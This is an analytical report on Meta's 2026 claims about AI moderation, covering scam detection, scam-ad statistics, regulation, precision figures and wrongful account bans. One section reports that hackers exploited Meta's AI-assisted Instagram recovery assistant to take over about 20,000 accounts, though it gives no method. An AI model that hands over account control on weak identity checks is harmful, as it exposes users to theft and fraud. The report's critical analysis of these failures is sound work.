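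The result is believable, partly because LLMs are well suited to detecting celebrity impersonation. Meta says on the companion page that its AI considers profile details, posting patterns and other signs of impersonation as well as a matching name. Reviewers can consider these too, but they need time to open the profile and read old posts, and they need to know who the celebrity is. A reviewer in Manila may never have heard of a Brazilian television presenter, while an LLM's training data probably includes a good deal about her.

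That advantage would shrink when scammers impersonate local doctors and financial advisers, as they now prefer to do. An LLM's training data may contain nothing about a small-town family doctor, so the model would have to judge the account by its behaviour. It might still do better than a hurried reviewer, but success with celebrities is weak evidence for that, because they are the people its training data covers best.

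### One account takeover

In one of Meta's March examples, its AI prevented an account takeover. Meta wrote that the new login location, the new password and the profile edits would, "in isolation, look harmless to a person reviewing the account". A hijacked account belongs to a real person, so it isn't a fake account.

The comparison is uneven because Meta's imaginary reviewer saw the three changes "in isolation", while the AI saw them together. A person who saw all three listed together might well have become suspicious, and a simple program could have flagged any account with all three. The example shows the value of combining evidence, which doesn't necessarily require an LLM.

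It is also a single case, and very different systems could produce it. Suppose 100,000 accounts go through all three changes in a week, and hijackers are behind 1,000 of them. A system that locked all 100,000 would stop every hijacking but lock out 99,000 owners. A more cautious system might lock only 50 accounts, all of them hijacked, and miss the other 950. Meta could tell the same success story about either system. Users would find the first intolerable, and Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported that Meta's AI was already deleting accounts by mistake.

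### The support assistant is a different system

*Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* (Koebler, 2026) wrongly attributes the takeover example to the Meta AI support assistant, although Meta had listed it under content enforcement. The assistant responds to users' requests about their accounts, while the enforcement models look for violations without needing a request.

The mix-up matters because the assistant was soon involved in a serious security failure. Koebler reported on 1 June 2026 that hackers said they had used it to break into prominent Instagram accounts. Their claims coincided with takeovers of the accounts of the Obama White House and the cosmetics retailer Sephora. Meta confirmed in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, that outsiders had exploited a vulnerability in an "AI-assisted" system for recovering Instagram accounts.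 It had discovered the vulnerability on 31 May. Meta's filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* lists 20,225 people as affected.

Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) cited a higher figure from The New York Times, which reported that the incident affected about 34,000 users. Intruders reportedly got into roughly 20,000 of those users' accounts, exposing details such as phone numbers and birth dates. The two figures may therefore be consistent on how many accounts the intruders entered.

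Meta disabled the recovery tool, reset passwords and began reviewing how people recover their accounts, according to TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*. Meta also notified the affected users and regulators. Android Authority reported that Meta blamed weak identity checks around the AI model, paused only this tool and continued its other plans for AI support.

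The failure shows the danger of letting a chatbot change who controls an account without adequate checks. It doesn't show that Meta's enforcement models are bad at recognising impersonators or other violations, because those models were used for a different task. But it is relevant to the takeover example. Some victims found that their usernames had changed after intruders reset their passwords, which resembles the pattern Meta said its enforcement AI could recognise. It isn't clear whether that AI was monitoring Instagram accounts at the time or stopped any of the takeovers.

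## How much of the scam problem do Meta's figures cover?

Meta's figure of 5,000 scam attempts a day covers only phishing, in which scammers trick people into giving away their login details. It leaves out fake investments, shops, job offers and romances, although a scammer can use a stolen account for any of these. Meta wrote that its AI was "finding and mitigating" those 5,000 attempts on top of what its review teams already caught, so the figure doesn't compare the AI with the reviewers.

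How much an extra 5,000 a day matters depends on the total. If scammers make 10,000 such attempts a day and Meta was already stopping 1,000, the share it stops rises from 10% to 60%. If they make a million and Meta was already stopping half, the share rises from 50% to 50.5%. Meta published neither the total nor the number it was already stopping. It also didn't define an attempt, so a fake login page sent to 1,000 people could count once or 1,000 times. "Mitigating" is also vaguer than "removing", since it might include showing someone a warning.

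Still, preventing one stolen login can protect several people from scams. In a prize-winning series on Meta, republished by The Pulitzer Prizes, Reuters reported that someone hacked a Royal Canadian Air Force recruiter's Facebook account in October 2024 and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme to her friends. A former army officer who thought he was talking to her lost C$40,000, and at least four of her other military colleagues also fell for the scam. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports about the account before taking it offline. Meta declined to comment.

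In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users sent about 100,000 valid reports a week about scammers messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. The mishandled reports came to almost 14,000 a day, nearly three times the number of attempts the AI later stopped. The two figures count different things, and Meta may handle reports better now. But at that time, it could have stopped many more scams by acting on these reports, without improving its detection.

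### The 7% fall in ad views

Meta credited the AI that had spotted the fake sporting goods store with the 7% fall in views of ads with scams and other serious violations. It didn't say how it measured the fall, in which countries or over what period.

Meta may have compared views before and after it switched the system on. That method credits the system with the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime. For example, internal documents that Reuters reviewed show that Meta staff had noticed the scam rate on its platforms falls worldwide during China's Golden Week holiday in October, when hundreds of millions of people there travel. A test that began just before the holiday could show a fall even if the AI did nothing.

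A split test avoids this problem by switching the system on for a random half of users and comparing them with the rest over the same weeks, so a holiday affects both halves equally. But hiding ads from one half can change what the other half sees. If each half would normally see 1,000 scam ads and the AI hides 36 of them from the protected half, the scammers' unspent budget could buy 36 more views in the other half. The protected users would then see 964 scam ads and the others 1,036, so the protected users would see 7% fewer even though the total hadn't changed. This could happen only if the AI hid the ads from some users without removing them. Meta's staff found the same kind of displacement between countries when Taiwan tightened its rules on advertisers.

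The 7% also combines scams with "other serious violations", which Meta didn't list. If scams made up half of the views, the result could mean that scam views fell 14% and the rest didn't change, or the reverse. The first is more likely for a system that recognises fake shops, but Meta could have shown which happened by publishing separate figures.

The length of the test matters because scammers adapt. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a group that imitated well-known convenience stores in Taiwan and registered slightly altered web addresses as quickly as Meta blocked the old ones. Meta eventually blocked more than 10,000 of these addresses. It compared new registrations with patterns linked to the brand, which let it find addresses before the scammers had used them on its apps. That method doesn't involve judging a shop's logo or prices, so it may hold up better once scammers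 learn to charge believable prices.

Meta also wrote in March that AI would help it catch scams "faster", but it published no measurement of time, such as the median number of hours between an ad's launch and its removal. Speed could be one of the AI's advantages. According to the documents that Reuters reviewed, Meta left suspicious ads from its biggest Chinese ad agencies running until a person had checked them, which could take days or never happen. Staff wrote that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach huge audiences. An AI that checked those ads within minutes could prevent a lot of harm even if it judged them no better than a person would.

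### Attempts, ads and views

If the AI stops 5,000 phishing attempts a day, it would stop about 1.8 million a year. Meta removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, or about 436,000 a day, including about 35,000 a day that it removed only after someone reported them. Internal estimates of how often users encounter scams are far higher still.

| Daily figure | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Phishing attempts that the AI found and review teams had not | Early tests, announced March 2026 |
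| About 14,000 | Valid user reports of scam messages | 2023 |
| About 436,000 | Scam ads that Meta removed | 2025 |
| 15 billion | Views of "higher risk" scam ads | Internal estimate, December 2024 |
| 22 billion | Users' exposures to organic scams, which scammers spread without paid ads | Internal estimate, December 2024 |

These figures use different units, so a ratio between them would be meaningless. An ad that software blocks before it runs has no views, while one that gets through may have millions. A single scam can also consist of many ads. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions one that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions. Meta has also used the word "attempts" in two senses. In March it used the word for what its AI stopped, but in 2024 its staff had used it for the 22 billion organic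 scams that users encountered each day.

The 15 billion figure is an estimate of how many times a day people see scam ads with clear signs of fraud, so total daily views of all scam ads would be higher. Lawyers and journalists often misreport it as the number of ads. *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta’s Role* (2026), published by BLB&G, a law firm representing the Californian county against Meta, refers to "15 billion scam ads daily".

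If the AI reduced all the views in the estimate by 7%, people would see about a billion fewer high-risk scam ads every day, and would still see almost 14 billion. It is far from certain that the 7% would apply to all of those views, because Meta never said how widely it ran the test.

Meta's main objection is to the leaked revenue estimate. Staff had projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that this projection was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later arrived at a lower number, but he declined to give it. At a briefing in March 2026, another Meta official called the 10% figure "misleading" and also gave no alternative, according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*.

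The objection is partly reasonable. The 10.1% also included illegal gambling and banned medical products, so it was not an estimate of revenue from scams alone. But according to another internal document, higher-risk scam ads brought in about $7 billion a year, and Stone's criticism of the broader projection doesn't show that this narrower figure was wrong too. He also said more generally that the documents gave a selective view of Meta's approach.

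The number of scam ads a platform removes doesn't show how big its scam problem is. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* compares the 134 million scam ads that Meta had removed by November 2025 with the 415 million that Google removed in 2024, and takes the gap as a sign that Meta was doing worse. The gap could equally mean that Google had more scam ads to remove. Platformer also points out that no platform publishes the prevalence of scams, the one figure that would allow a fair comparison. Meta promised more comprehensive scam data in March 2026, but in December it was still citing a total of 159 million removed ads.

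Meta also cites a drop in user reports of scam ads as evidence of progress. Stone told Reuters in November 2025 that reports had fallen by 58% in 18 months, a period that ended before Meta announced its new AI results. The drop is weak evidence anyway. Meta had ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports of scam messages, which gave users a reason to stop reporting.

### What happens after Meta detects a scammer

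Detecting a scammer and stopping one are separate steps. According to the documents that Reuters reviewed, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. If the software correctly gives each of 1,000 advertisers a 90% chance of being a scammer, about 900 of them are scammers, yet Meta would ban none. The high threshold protects the 100 or so honest advertisers in the group, so there is a case for it. Better AI could raise the software's estimates for the 900, but how many of them Meta then bans depends on where it sets the threshold.

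Meta sells ads by auction, and it charged suspected scammers below the threshold more to win. In a simplified auction, suppose an honest shop bids $10 and a suspect has to beat that bid by 50%. A scammer willing to pay up to $12 loses, because winning would cost $15. A scammer willing to pay $20 still wins, and Meta earns $15 instead of $10. The policy therefore reduces scam ads while raising the income from those that remain. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the months after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall.

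The penalty also applied to some very large customers. Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, which was on an internal list of Meta's top 200 advertisers, broke its rules on deceptive practices. Meta responded by charging the company more. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company but did not say when.

In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion over six months from scam ads that its staff considered a higher legal risk, so a strict limit would have let the team block ads worth less than 4% of that income. Revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest ads counted towards the limit too. A more precise AI would block fewer honest ads, leaving more of the limit for scam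 ads, but it couldn't raise the limit. Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a document about revenue projections and was not a hard limit.

Meta's experience in China suggests how much these decisions matter. Staff calculated that ads for scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content made up 19% of Meta's revenue from Chinese advertisers in 2024. A dedicated team with stronger enforcement tools cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Halving the share in six months is a much bigger change than 7%, though shares of revenue and numbers of views aren't directly comparable.

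Stone replied that the team was always meant to be temporary. He denied that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had ordered its closure, and said Zuckerberg had told staff to "redouble" their efforts worldwide, including in China. He added that Meta's automated systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese business partners over 18 months, usually before users saw them.

In November 2025 a Reuters reporter, Jeff Horwitz, tested the system by paying resellers for access to ad accounts, most of them belonging to Meta's Chinese partners, and telling the resellers he wanted to run banned ads. His ads offered a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year, and reached over 20,000 people. When Horwitz had tried advertising without such an account, Meta's software had shut down flagged ads at once, which suggests that it could recognise the problem. But the partners'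 accounts were protected, so suspicious ads kept running until a person had checked them. Meta said its rules forbid Chinese partners from working with foreign resellers, and it put its partner programme under review.

### Scams that broke no rule

In autumn 2024, police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff concluded that only 23% of them, or about 34, broke the company's rules. An internal presentation described the rest as violating "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". According to Reuters, the examples that Meta left up included fake concert tickets, job ads from people falsely claiming to represent big technology companies, and offers of 80% off a designer brand.

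This is a serious limitation for an AI that works by applying written rules. An AI that applied them perfectly would have caught all 34 violations and left the other 112 scams online. Meta could then have reported that it caught 100% of violations, even though it had caught only 23% of the scams in the police's examples. Meta said in March that it would not change its Community Standards as part of the move to AI. The police chose the examples, so 23% isn't an estimate for scams in general. Meta may also have closed some of the gaps since 2024.

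The gaps extended beyond Singapore. In April 2025 Meta's staff found $250,000 worth of cryptocurrency scam ads from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister, and noted that Meta's policies "would not flag this account". Stone replied that Meta had removed the ads for other reasons. This suggests that Meta can sometimes remove scams that its rules don't specifically cover, but if it relies on finding other violations, it will miss scammers who commit none.

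### Cleaning up the Ad Library

Outsiders can look for scam ads in Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. In 2024 Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify the identity of every advertiser. Its staff realised that Japanese officials were judging the company by searching the library. The staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to look for scams, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent.

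The documents that Reuters reviewed show staff wanted to change the "prevalence perception" of scams. They wrote about making problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, the staff's own searches found no scam ads for four days in a row. A Japanese legislator publicly welcomed the improvement, and Japan didn't introduce the rule. Meta then added the method to a global playbook and used it in other markets, including the United States and India.

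Stone called it "disingenuous" to suggest this was misleading. He said that Meta deleted the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, and that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform.

He is right that the deletions protected some people. But a search stops being a fair test once the company knows which words the searcher will use. Suppose a country has 100,000 scam ads and officials' usual searches turn up 1,000 of them. If Meta deletes those 1,000, the officials will find no scam ads, even though the total has fallen by only 1%. A regulator could get a better estimate by sampling all ads at random, or by using search terms that Meta couldn't predict.

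### What outsiders have counted

Some outside figures don't depend on Meta's choice of what to count. In the EU, governments appoint organisations as "trusted flaggers", and platforms are supposed to handle their reports of illegal content first. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian group that studies disinformation, is one of them. According to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026), Debunk.org reported 26,255 Facebook pages in its first nine months in the role, from April to December 2025, and estimated that they had run about 5.9 million ads. Meta removed 99.8% of what the group reported, after an average of 75 hours.

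The high removal rate means Meta agreed with Debunk.org almost every time, so these were hardly borderline cases, yet Meta's own systems had not removed them. The estimate equals nearly 4% of all the scam ads Meta removed worldwide that year, which is a lot for one organisation to find. The headline's term "scam ads" is too narrow, because about 2.2 million of the ads promoted illegal gambling. Debunk.org also estimated a combined reach of 2.34 billion, but warned that this counts a person once for every ad they saw.

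Outside tips help Meta find more scam activity than the tips themselves describe. Meta's threat report describes ads that lured older Americans to scam websites with talk of government benefits. Investigators started with a few ad accounts they learned of through a programme for sharing information with banks and other partners, and eventually removed more than 10,000 accounts and other assets. Banks learn about scams from their customers' losses, and that information isn't available to an AI given only ads and posts.

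Data on losses comes closest to measuring the harm. A British regulator found that Meta's products played a part in 54% of payment-scam losses in 2023, according to Reuters. In February 2024, police in Singapore reported that more than 90% of social media fraud victims there had been scammed through Facebook or Instagram. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. The large number of people who use Meta's apps partly explains these figures. All three figures are from before the March 2026 announcement, so they can't show whether the new AI works, but updated versions could.

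Meta stresses that scams reach people in many ways. Its threat report cites a 2026 Gallup survey, which Meta helped fund, in which Americans encountered scams by phone call and text message as often as on social media, email and messaging apps. Encountering a scam is different from losing money to one, so the survey doesn't contradict the data on losses.

### Checking who the advertisers are

Meta could also make it harder for scammers to advertise. In most countries, a scammer whom Meta has banned can return with a new email address and an invented name. Advertiser verification requires proof of identity before an ad can run, so it can keep some scammers out even when their ads look harmless.

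Taiwan made verification compulsory for all advertisers on the major platforms and threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for each scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines could exceed its profits in Taiwan, and the company complied. Singapore was the other market Reuters named as requiring verification. In Meta's tests in the two markets, scam ads fell immediately by up to 29%.

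Taiwan's government reported much larger drops over a year, 96% in investment scam ads and 94% in ads that impersonated someone. It attributed them to stricter regulation as a whole. Taiwan had also built its own AI to scan Meta's ads and set up a website where the public could report scams, so verification can't explain all of the decline.

Some of the fall came from scam ads moving to other countries. Many scammers advertise in several countries at once, and when Taiwan's rules blocked an ad, Meta's system showed it more often elsewhere. Meta's staff wrote that the revenue and the harm moved too. The obvious remedy would be to verify advertisers everywhere, which staff believed Meta could do in under six weeks in any country. They estimated that this would cost about $2 billion and that Meta could lose up to 4.8% of its revenue because some advertisers would fail or refuse the check. Meta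 considered announcing such a plan in 2025 but dropped it.

Stone told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other tools. In March 2026 Meta set a target of getting 90% of its ad revenue from verified advertisers by the end of the year, up from 70%. It said the remaining 10% would come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops.

Meta can meet a target based on revenue while leaving many advertisers unverified, because small ones contribute little each. If 100 large companies spend $900,000 together and 10,000 small advertisers spend $10 each, verifying only the large ones meets the 90% target but leaves 99% of advertisers unchecked. Google's figure is the share of advertisers it has verified, more than 90%, which is a different and probably more demanding measure. Meta says its checks will cover the highest-risk categories, which should help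 if it can identify them. But new scammers start small, and in a 2022 analysis Meta found that 70% of its newly active advertisers were promoting scams, banned goods or low-quality products. Stone said Meta often disables such accounts quickly, some on the day they are created.

### Regulators and courts

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, reached a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, by failing to protect people from scam ads. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to millions of deceptive ads with billions of views in the EU. The Commission criticised Meta for not doing enough to detect the fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, and for giving users poor tools to report them. If reporting is difficult, a fall in reports is even weaker evidence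 of a fall in scams.

The Commission's suggested remedies include advertiser verification and better training and resources for human reviewers. The second is in tension with Meta's plan to use fewer contractors, although the Commission didn't object to AI and also asked for effective ways of finding scam ads proactively. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its annual turnover, or more than $12 billion based on 2025 revenue. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), and pointed to the scam ads and 16 million scam-linked accounts it had removed. Those totals don't measure how many scam ads people saw, which is the subject of the Commission's complaint.

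The Consumer Federation of America sued Meta over scam ads in April 2026, Santa Clara County followed in May, and in October Rhode Island became the first US state to do so. Rhode Island's complaint relies partly on the documents that Reuters reviewed, so it doesn't independently confirm the estimates it repeats from them. Stanciuc reported that the state also alleges that Meta's AI advertising tools sometimes helped scammers. Horwitz had seen how this could happen when he placed his test ads and a Meta tool offered him ten AI-generated variants, one of which asked readers whether they were "tired of living paycheck to paycheck".

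Such tools matter legally because of Section 230, a US law that usually protects platforms from liability for what other people publish. If Meta helped create an ad, the protection may not apply. American Banker reported that two federal judges had let lawsuits over scam ads continue on roughly this theory, though the law professor Eric Goldman considers both rulings outliers. *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that another judge dismissed a case for now in March 2026 because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that Meta co-created the ads.

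Other cases concern what Meta promised its users. MediaPost's *Judge Largely Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scam Ads* reports that in autumn 2025 a judge allowed Facebook users to argue that Meta had broken its contract with them by failing to deal with scam ads. One of them had lost about $49 trying to buy a car-engine kit. In July 2026, users in an appeal argued that Meta "has the capacity" to keep scammers off Facebook, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026).

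Meta responded to a scam-ads suit that September by saying its terms don't promise the "impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). This is compatible with what Meta said about its AI in March, because a system can stop 5,000 phishing attempts a day that everyone else missed and still let many scams through.

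## Do fewer posts and accounts get removed by mistake?

An AI that stops more scams could also remove more legitimate posts and accounts. Meta says its new systems make fewer such mistakes, and since December 2025 it has published precision figures that allow a partial check of that claim.

### How Meta estimates precision

Meta takes a sample of the content it has acted on, and people label each item again as violating or harmless. The share they label as violating is the estimated precision. Sometimes two people label the same item, and if they disagree, a third decides.

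A sample gives only an approximate answer, so Meta's method produces a range with 95% confidence. If people relabelled 1,000 removals and found 900 correct, the estimated precision would be 90%, with a range of about 88% to 92%. With 10,000 removals, the range would shrink to about 89.4% to 90.6%. Meta's explanation mistakenly describes a precision of 98% to 99% as 9,800 to 9,900 items in 10,000 being "incorrectly identified as violating", when it must mean correctly.

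| Period | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | Over 90% | Over 87% |
| End of the first half of 2026 | Around 91% | Around 92% |

These headline figures come without ranges or sample sizes. The change on Facebook is so small that rounding or chance could explain it. On Instagram, the share of removals that were wrong fell from as much as 13% to about 8%, a relative drop of up to almost 40%. Chance would rarely produce a drop that large, even with samples of only 1,000.

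About one in ten of Meta's removals in the third quarter of 2025 was a mistake. Meta also states these mistakes as less than 0.1% of all content, which makes them look much rarer. That percentage depends heavily on how much people post. If people post a million items and Meta removes 5,000, 500 of them wrongly, its mistakes are 0.05% of everything posted. If people post two million items and Meta makes the same removals and mistakes, the share halves to 0.025%.

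Such a small percentage can also amount to a very large number. Meta counted "hundreds of billions" of items, which means at least 200 billion, and 0.1% of that is 200 million. Particle's *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, a news aggregator's summary of the same release, gives lower totals of at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. If those totals are right, Meta was making more than half a million mistakes a day.

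### Removing less

In January 2025, more than a year before it announced the new systems, Meta said it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. It focused on serious violations and illegal activity such as drug sales, and cut back automated enforcement of its less severe rules. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the company had cut its mistakes in half by the time of its previous report, and weekly mistakes in the United States by more than 75% by August.

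LLMs can't have caused much of that fall. At the time, Meta used them only to clear harmless posts out of reviewers' queues, which may have prevented some wrongful removals, and was still testing them for other uses. The fall also left fewer mistakes for LLMs to prevent later. Of every 100 weekly mistakes in the United States before the change, fewer than 25 remained. If LLMs later prevented half of those, there would be about 12 fewer mistakes, compared with a drop of at least 75 before Meta deployed them.

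Removing fewer posts reduces the number of mistaken removals, whether software or people make the decisions. It can also raise the share of removals that are correct, if a company cuts back where it is wrong most often. In this invented example, Meta's software stops looking for insults, and Meta removes them only when users report them.

| Invented figures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drug posts removed (wrongly) | 600 (30) | 600 (30) |
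| Insults removed (wrongly) | 400 (80) | 100 (20) |
| All removals (wrongly) | 1,000 (110) | 700 (50) |
| Precision | 89% | 93% |

Mistakes fall by more than half and precision rises by four percentage points, even though Meta is no better at recognising violations. It still wrongly removes one in twenty of the drug posts it acts on and one in five of the insults. It also leaves up 240 real insults that it would previously have removed.

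Meta's changes to reduce mistakes seem to have let more harmful content through. Meta acknowledged that they made violent and graphic content more prevalent on Facebook in the second quarter, and said it had since taken steps to limit the increase. Social Media Today made the same point about the third-quarter figures, noting that the proactive rate for bullying and harassment had dropped by 20%. That is weaker evidence than prevalence, because a falling proactive rate doesn't prove that people saw more bullying.

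### How much of the later gain could come from LLMs?

The rise in precision on Instagram from just over 87% to about 92% is the change that LLMs could most plausibly explain. Meta reported that its rate of mistakes stayed about the same in the last quarter of 2025, apart from one brief episode. If that rate refers to precision, most of the improvement came in the first half of 2026, when Meta began to deploy the new systems.

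But the improvement Meta reports over human reviewers is too small to explain the whole rise. Meta said in mid-2026 that its new tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers. Even if reviewers had made every removal on Instagram and LLMs had then replaced them all, the share of removals that were mistakes would have fallen only from 13% to 11.3%, for a precision of about 89%. That leaves three percentage points unexplained. LLMs may have done unusually well on Instagram, or improved on the older software by more than they improved on people. Meta may also have tuned the older software, or removed fewer posts of the kinds it often gets wrong.

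On Facebook, where Meta was also deploying the new systems, precision rose by at most one percentage point. If mistakes had fallen across all removals by the 60% Meta announced for solicitation, Facebook's precision would have risen from about 90% to 96%.

Meta could answer much of this question by publishing precision, the share of removals that were correct, for each category of violation, with separate figures for LLMs, older software and human reviewers. A rise in precision within a category would be harder to attribute to a change in what Meta chose to remove than a rise in the overall figure would be.

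### A bug in late 2025

The exception in the last quarter of 2025 was a bug that, according to Meta, increased wrongful removals by over 100% "during a very brief period". Meta didn't say how long that period was, what went wrong or how many people lost posts.

A single software fault can cause many wrong decisions because it affects every post the software checks. If 15,000 reviewers each make 200 decisions a day, one who misunderstands a rule can get at most 200 decisions a day wrong as a result. If one program makes all three million decisions and applies that rule incorrectly, it repeats the mistake wherever the rule applies until someone notices. That may take a while if complaints go to another automated system. But engineers can correct a program once and restore the affected posts together, which is much easier than retraining thousands of people.

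Such a fault would barely change a three-month average. Suppose Meta removes 1,000 posts a day, 100 of them wrongly, and for three days a bug adds another 100 wrongful removals a day. Precision for the quarter falls only from 90% to 89.7%. A company comparing AI with reviewers should look at the worst days as well as the average, especially if the AI will replace people who make mistakes independently of one another.

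Meta didn't say whether the bug was in an LLM or in older software. The older systems were still doing most of the moderation, so the bug is weak evidence against LLMs in particular, but any system that works at this scale carries the same risk.

### What precision leaves out

Precision doesn't measure how many violations Meta missed. It also gives every wrongful removal the same weight, whether the post was a holiday photo or a flood warning, and whether it was restored within ten minutes or never.

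Meta can limit how widely a post spreads or stop an account from using certain features without removing anything, and a measure of correct removals can't capture these restrictions. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) describes complaints by President Lula's campaign during Brazil's 2026 presidential election that Meta had restricted sharing of some of his posts. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with those of his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally. Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment too.

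A worldwide average can also hide poor results in smaller languages. If 95% of removals are in large languages with 92% precision, and the other 5% are in small languages with 60%, overall precision is still above 90%. Meta says it samples content in multiple languages and is confident that the result is representative of the world. But a user who writes in Estonian would want to know the precision for Estonian, which a worldwide figure doesn't show.

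The largest gap is that Meta defines precision as a measure of *content* it acted on, and its explanation doesn't mention account bans. A ban usually does more harm than the loss of a post. Oversight Board member McConnell writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, and that people can lose their livelihoods, contacts and all their photos. Most of those accounts are probably fake, but even a tiny error rate could affect many people. If Meta wrongly banned one real user for every 1,000 fake accounts it disabled, two billion bans would include about two million mistakes.

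### The disputed bans

Complaints about wrongful bans became widespread in 2025. In the middle of the year, Meta admitted that a "technical error" had suspended Facebook Groups. According to the BBC's *Meta admits wrongly suspending Facebook Groups but denies wider problem*, Meta had removed one of these groups, whose more than 680,000 members shared memes about insects, under its rule on dangerous organisations. Meta said it had seen no significant increase in mistakes elsewhere.

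In August, however, the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reported that tens of thousands of people had been complaining for months about account bans, and that more than 500 had contacted the broadcaster. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of child sexual exploitation. One, a 21-year-old in Texas, wondered whether software had mistaken her and a friend of the same age for children in a photo of them wearing bikini tops. Meta restored her account about seven hours after the BBC asked its press office about it, but gave no reason. It often reversed bans after such enquiries but wouldn't comment on the wider complaints.

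Moon (2025) reported in July, in *Meta faces backlash in South Korea over mysterious account bans*, that Meta's South Korean office had acknowledged a technical error. The country's communications regulator later opened an investigation. An official quoted by Digital Today presumed that the mass suspensions of May and June 2025 were a side effect of changes to Instagram's algorithm, which followed pressure on Meta to protect children. If so, Meta was becoming stricter about child safety while relaxing its approach to less severe rules. It could then have wrongly removed fewer posts while wrongly banning more accounts.

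None of this shows how often Meta removes posts and accounts by mistake. A petition about the bans grew from almost 22,000 signatures in mid-2025 to more than 60,000 by July 2026, but some signers may have broken the rules, and many people with a legitimate complaint will never have heard of the petition. The cases that Meta reversed are better evidence because they prove that serious mistakes happened, but they don't show how common those mistakes were.

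Reports of mistaken bans also don't show that LLMs made the mistakes. Constantin reported that when The New York Times asked about five banned accounts, a Meta spokesman said the company's older tools had banned all five. If that is true, headlines blaming Meta's new AI for those bans were wrong. But it doesn't show that the new tools would have left the accounts alone, and Meta's claim of 13% fewer mistakes implies that they would still make 87 mistakes for every 100 that people make.

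Older automation also made mistakes with larger accounts in 2026. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a day of action to encourage early voting. Wallace reports that Andy Stone first blamed unusually high activity. The next day he said security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and had wrongly taken the account down. These systems look for suspicious traffic, so the case is little evidence of how well an LLM applies the Community Standards. The timing made the mistake much more harmful than a 90-minute suspension on an ordinary day would have been.

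The Oversight Board (2026) said Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the error. It asked why No Kings wasn't in cross-check, a programme that guarantees human review before Meta acts against some important accounts. Cross-check is a reasonable safeguard for a protest movement, but a dress shop owner will never be included, so it can't help them.

### The Oversight Board's first review of a ban

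Until 2026, the Oversight Board could review decisions about posts but not about whole accounts. Meta referred the first account case to the Board as a pilot, and the Board decided it on 4 June. The Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that Meta had permanently disabled. Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face.

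The Board upheld the ban in this case, its first about banning accounts. Meta's main mistake was leaving the threats up. The Board found that the company had acted far too slowly, because it reviewed the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew.

The decision is more useful for its account of how bans work. Meta can disable an account in two ways:

- **Strikes:** a violation can add a strike, which expires after a year. Meta disables the account when it has enough strikes, with a separate threshold for severe ones.
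- **A single severe violation:** Meta can disable an account at once for something like posting child sexual exploitation material or a credible threat of violence.

Mistakes do more harm on the second route. A user may get a strike and a warning if software mistakes an ordinary post for bullying, but can lose their account immediately if it mistakes a family photo for child abuse. Many of the more than 750 public comments on the case came from people who said this had happened to them.

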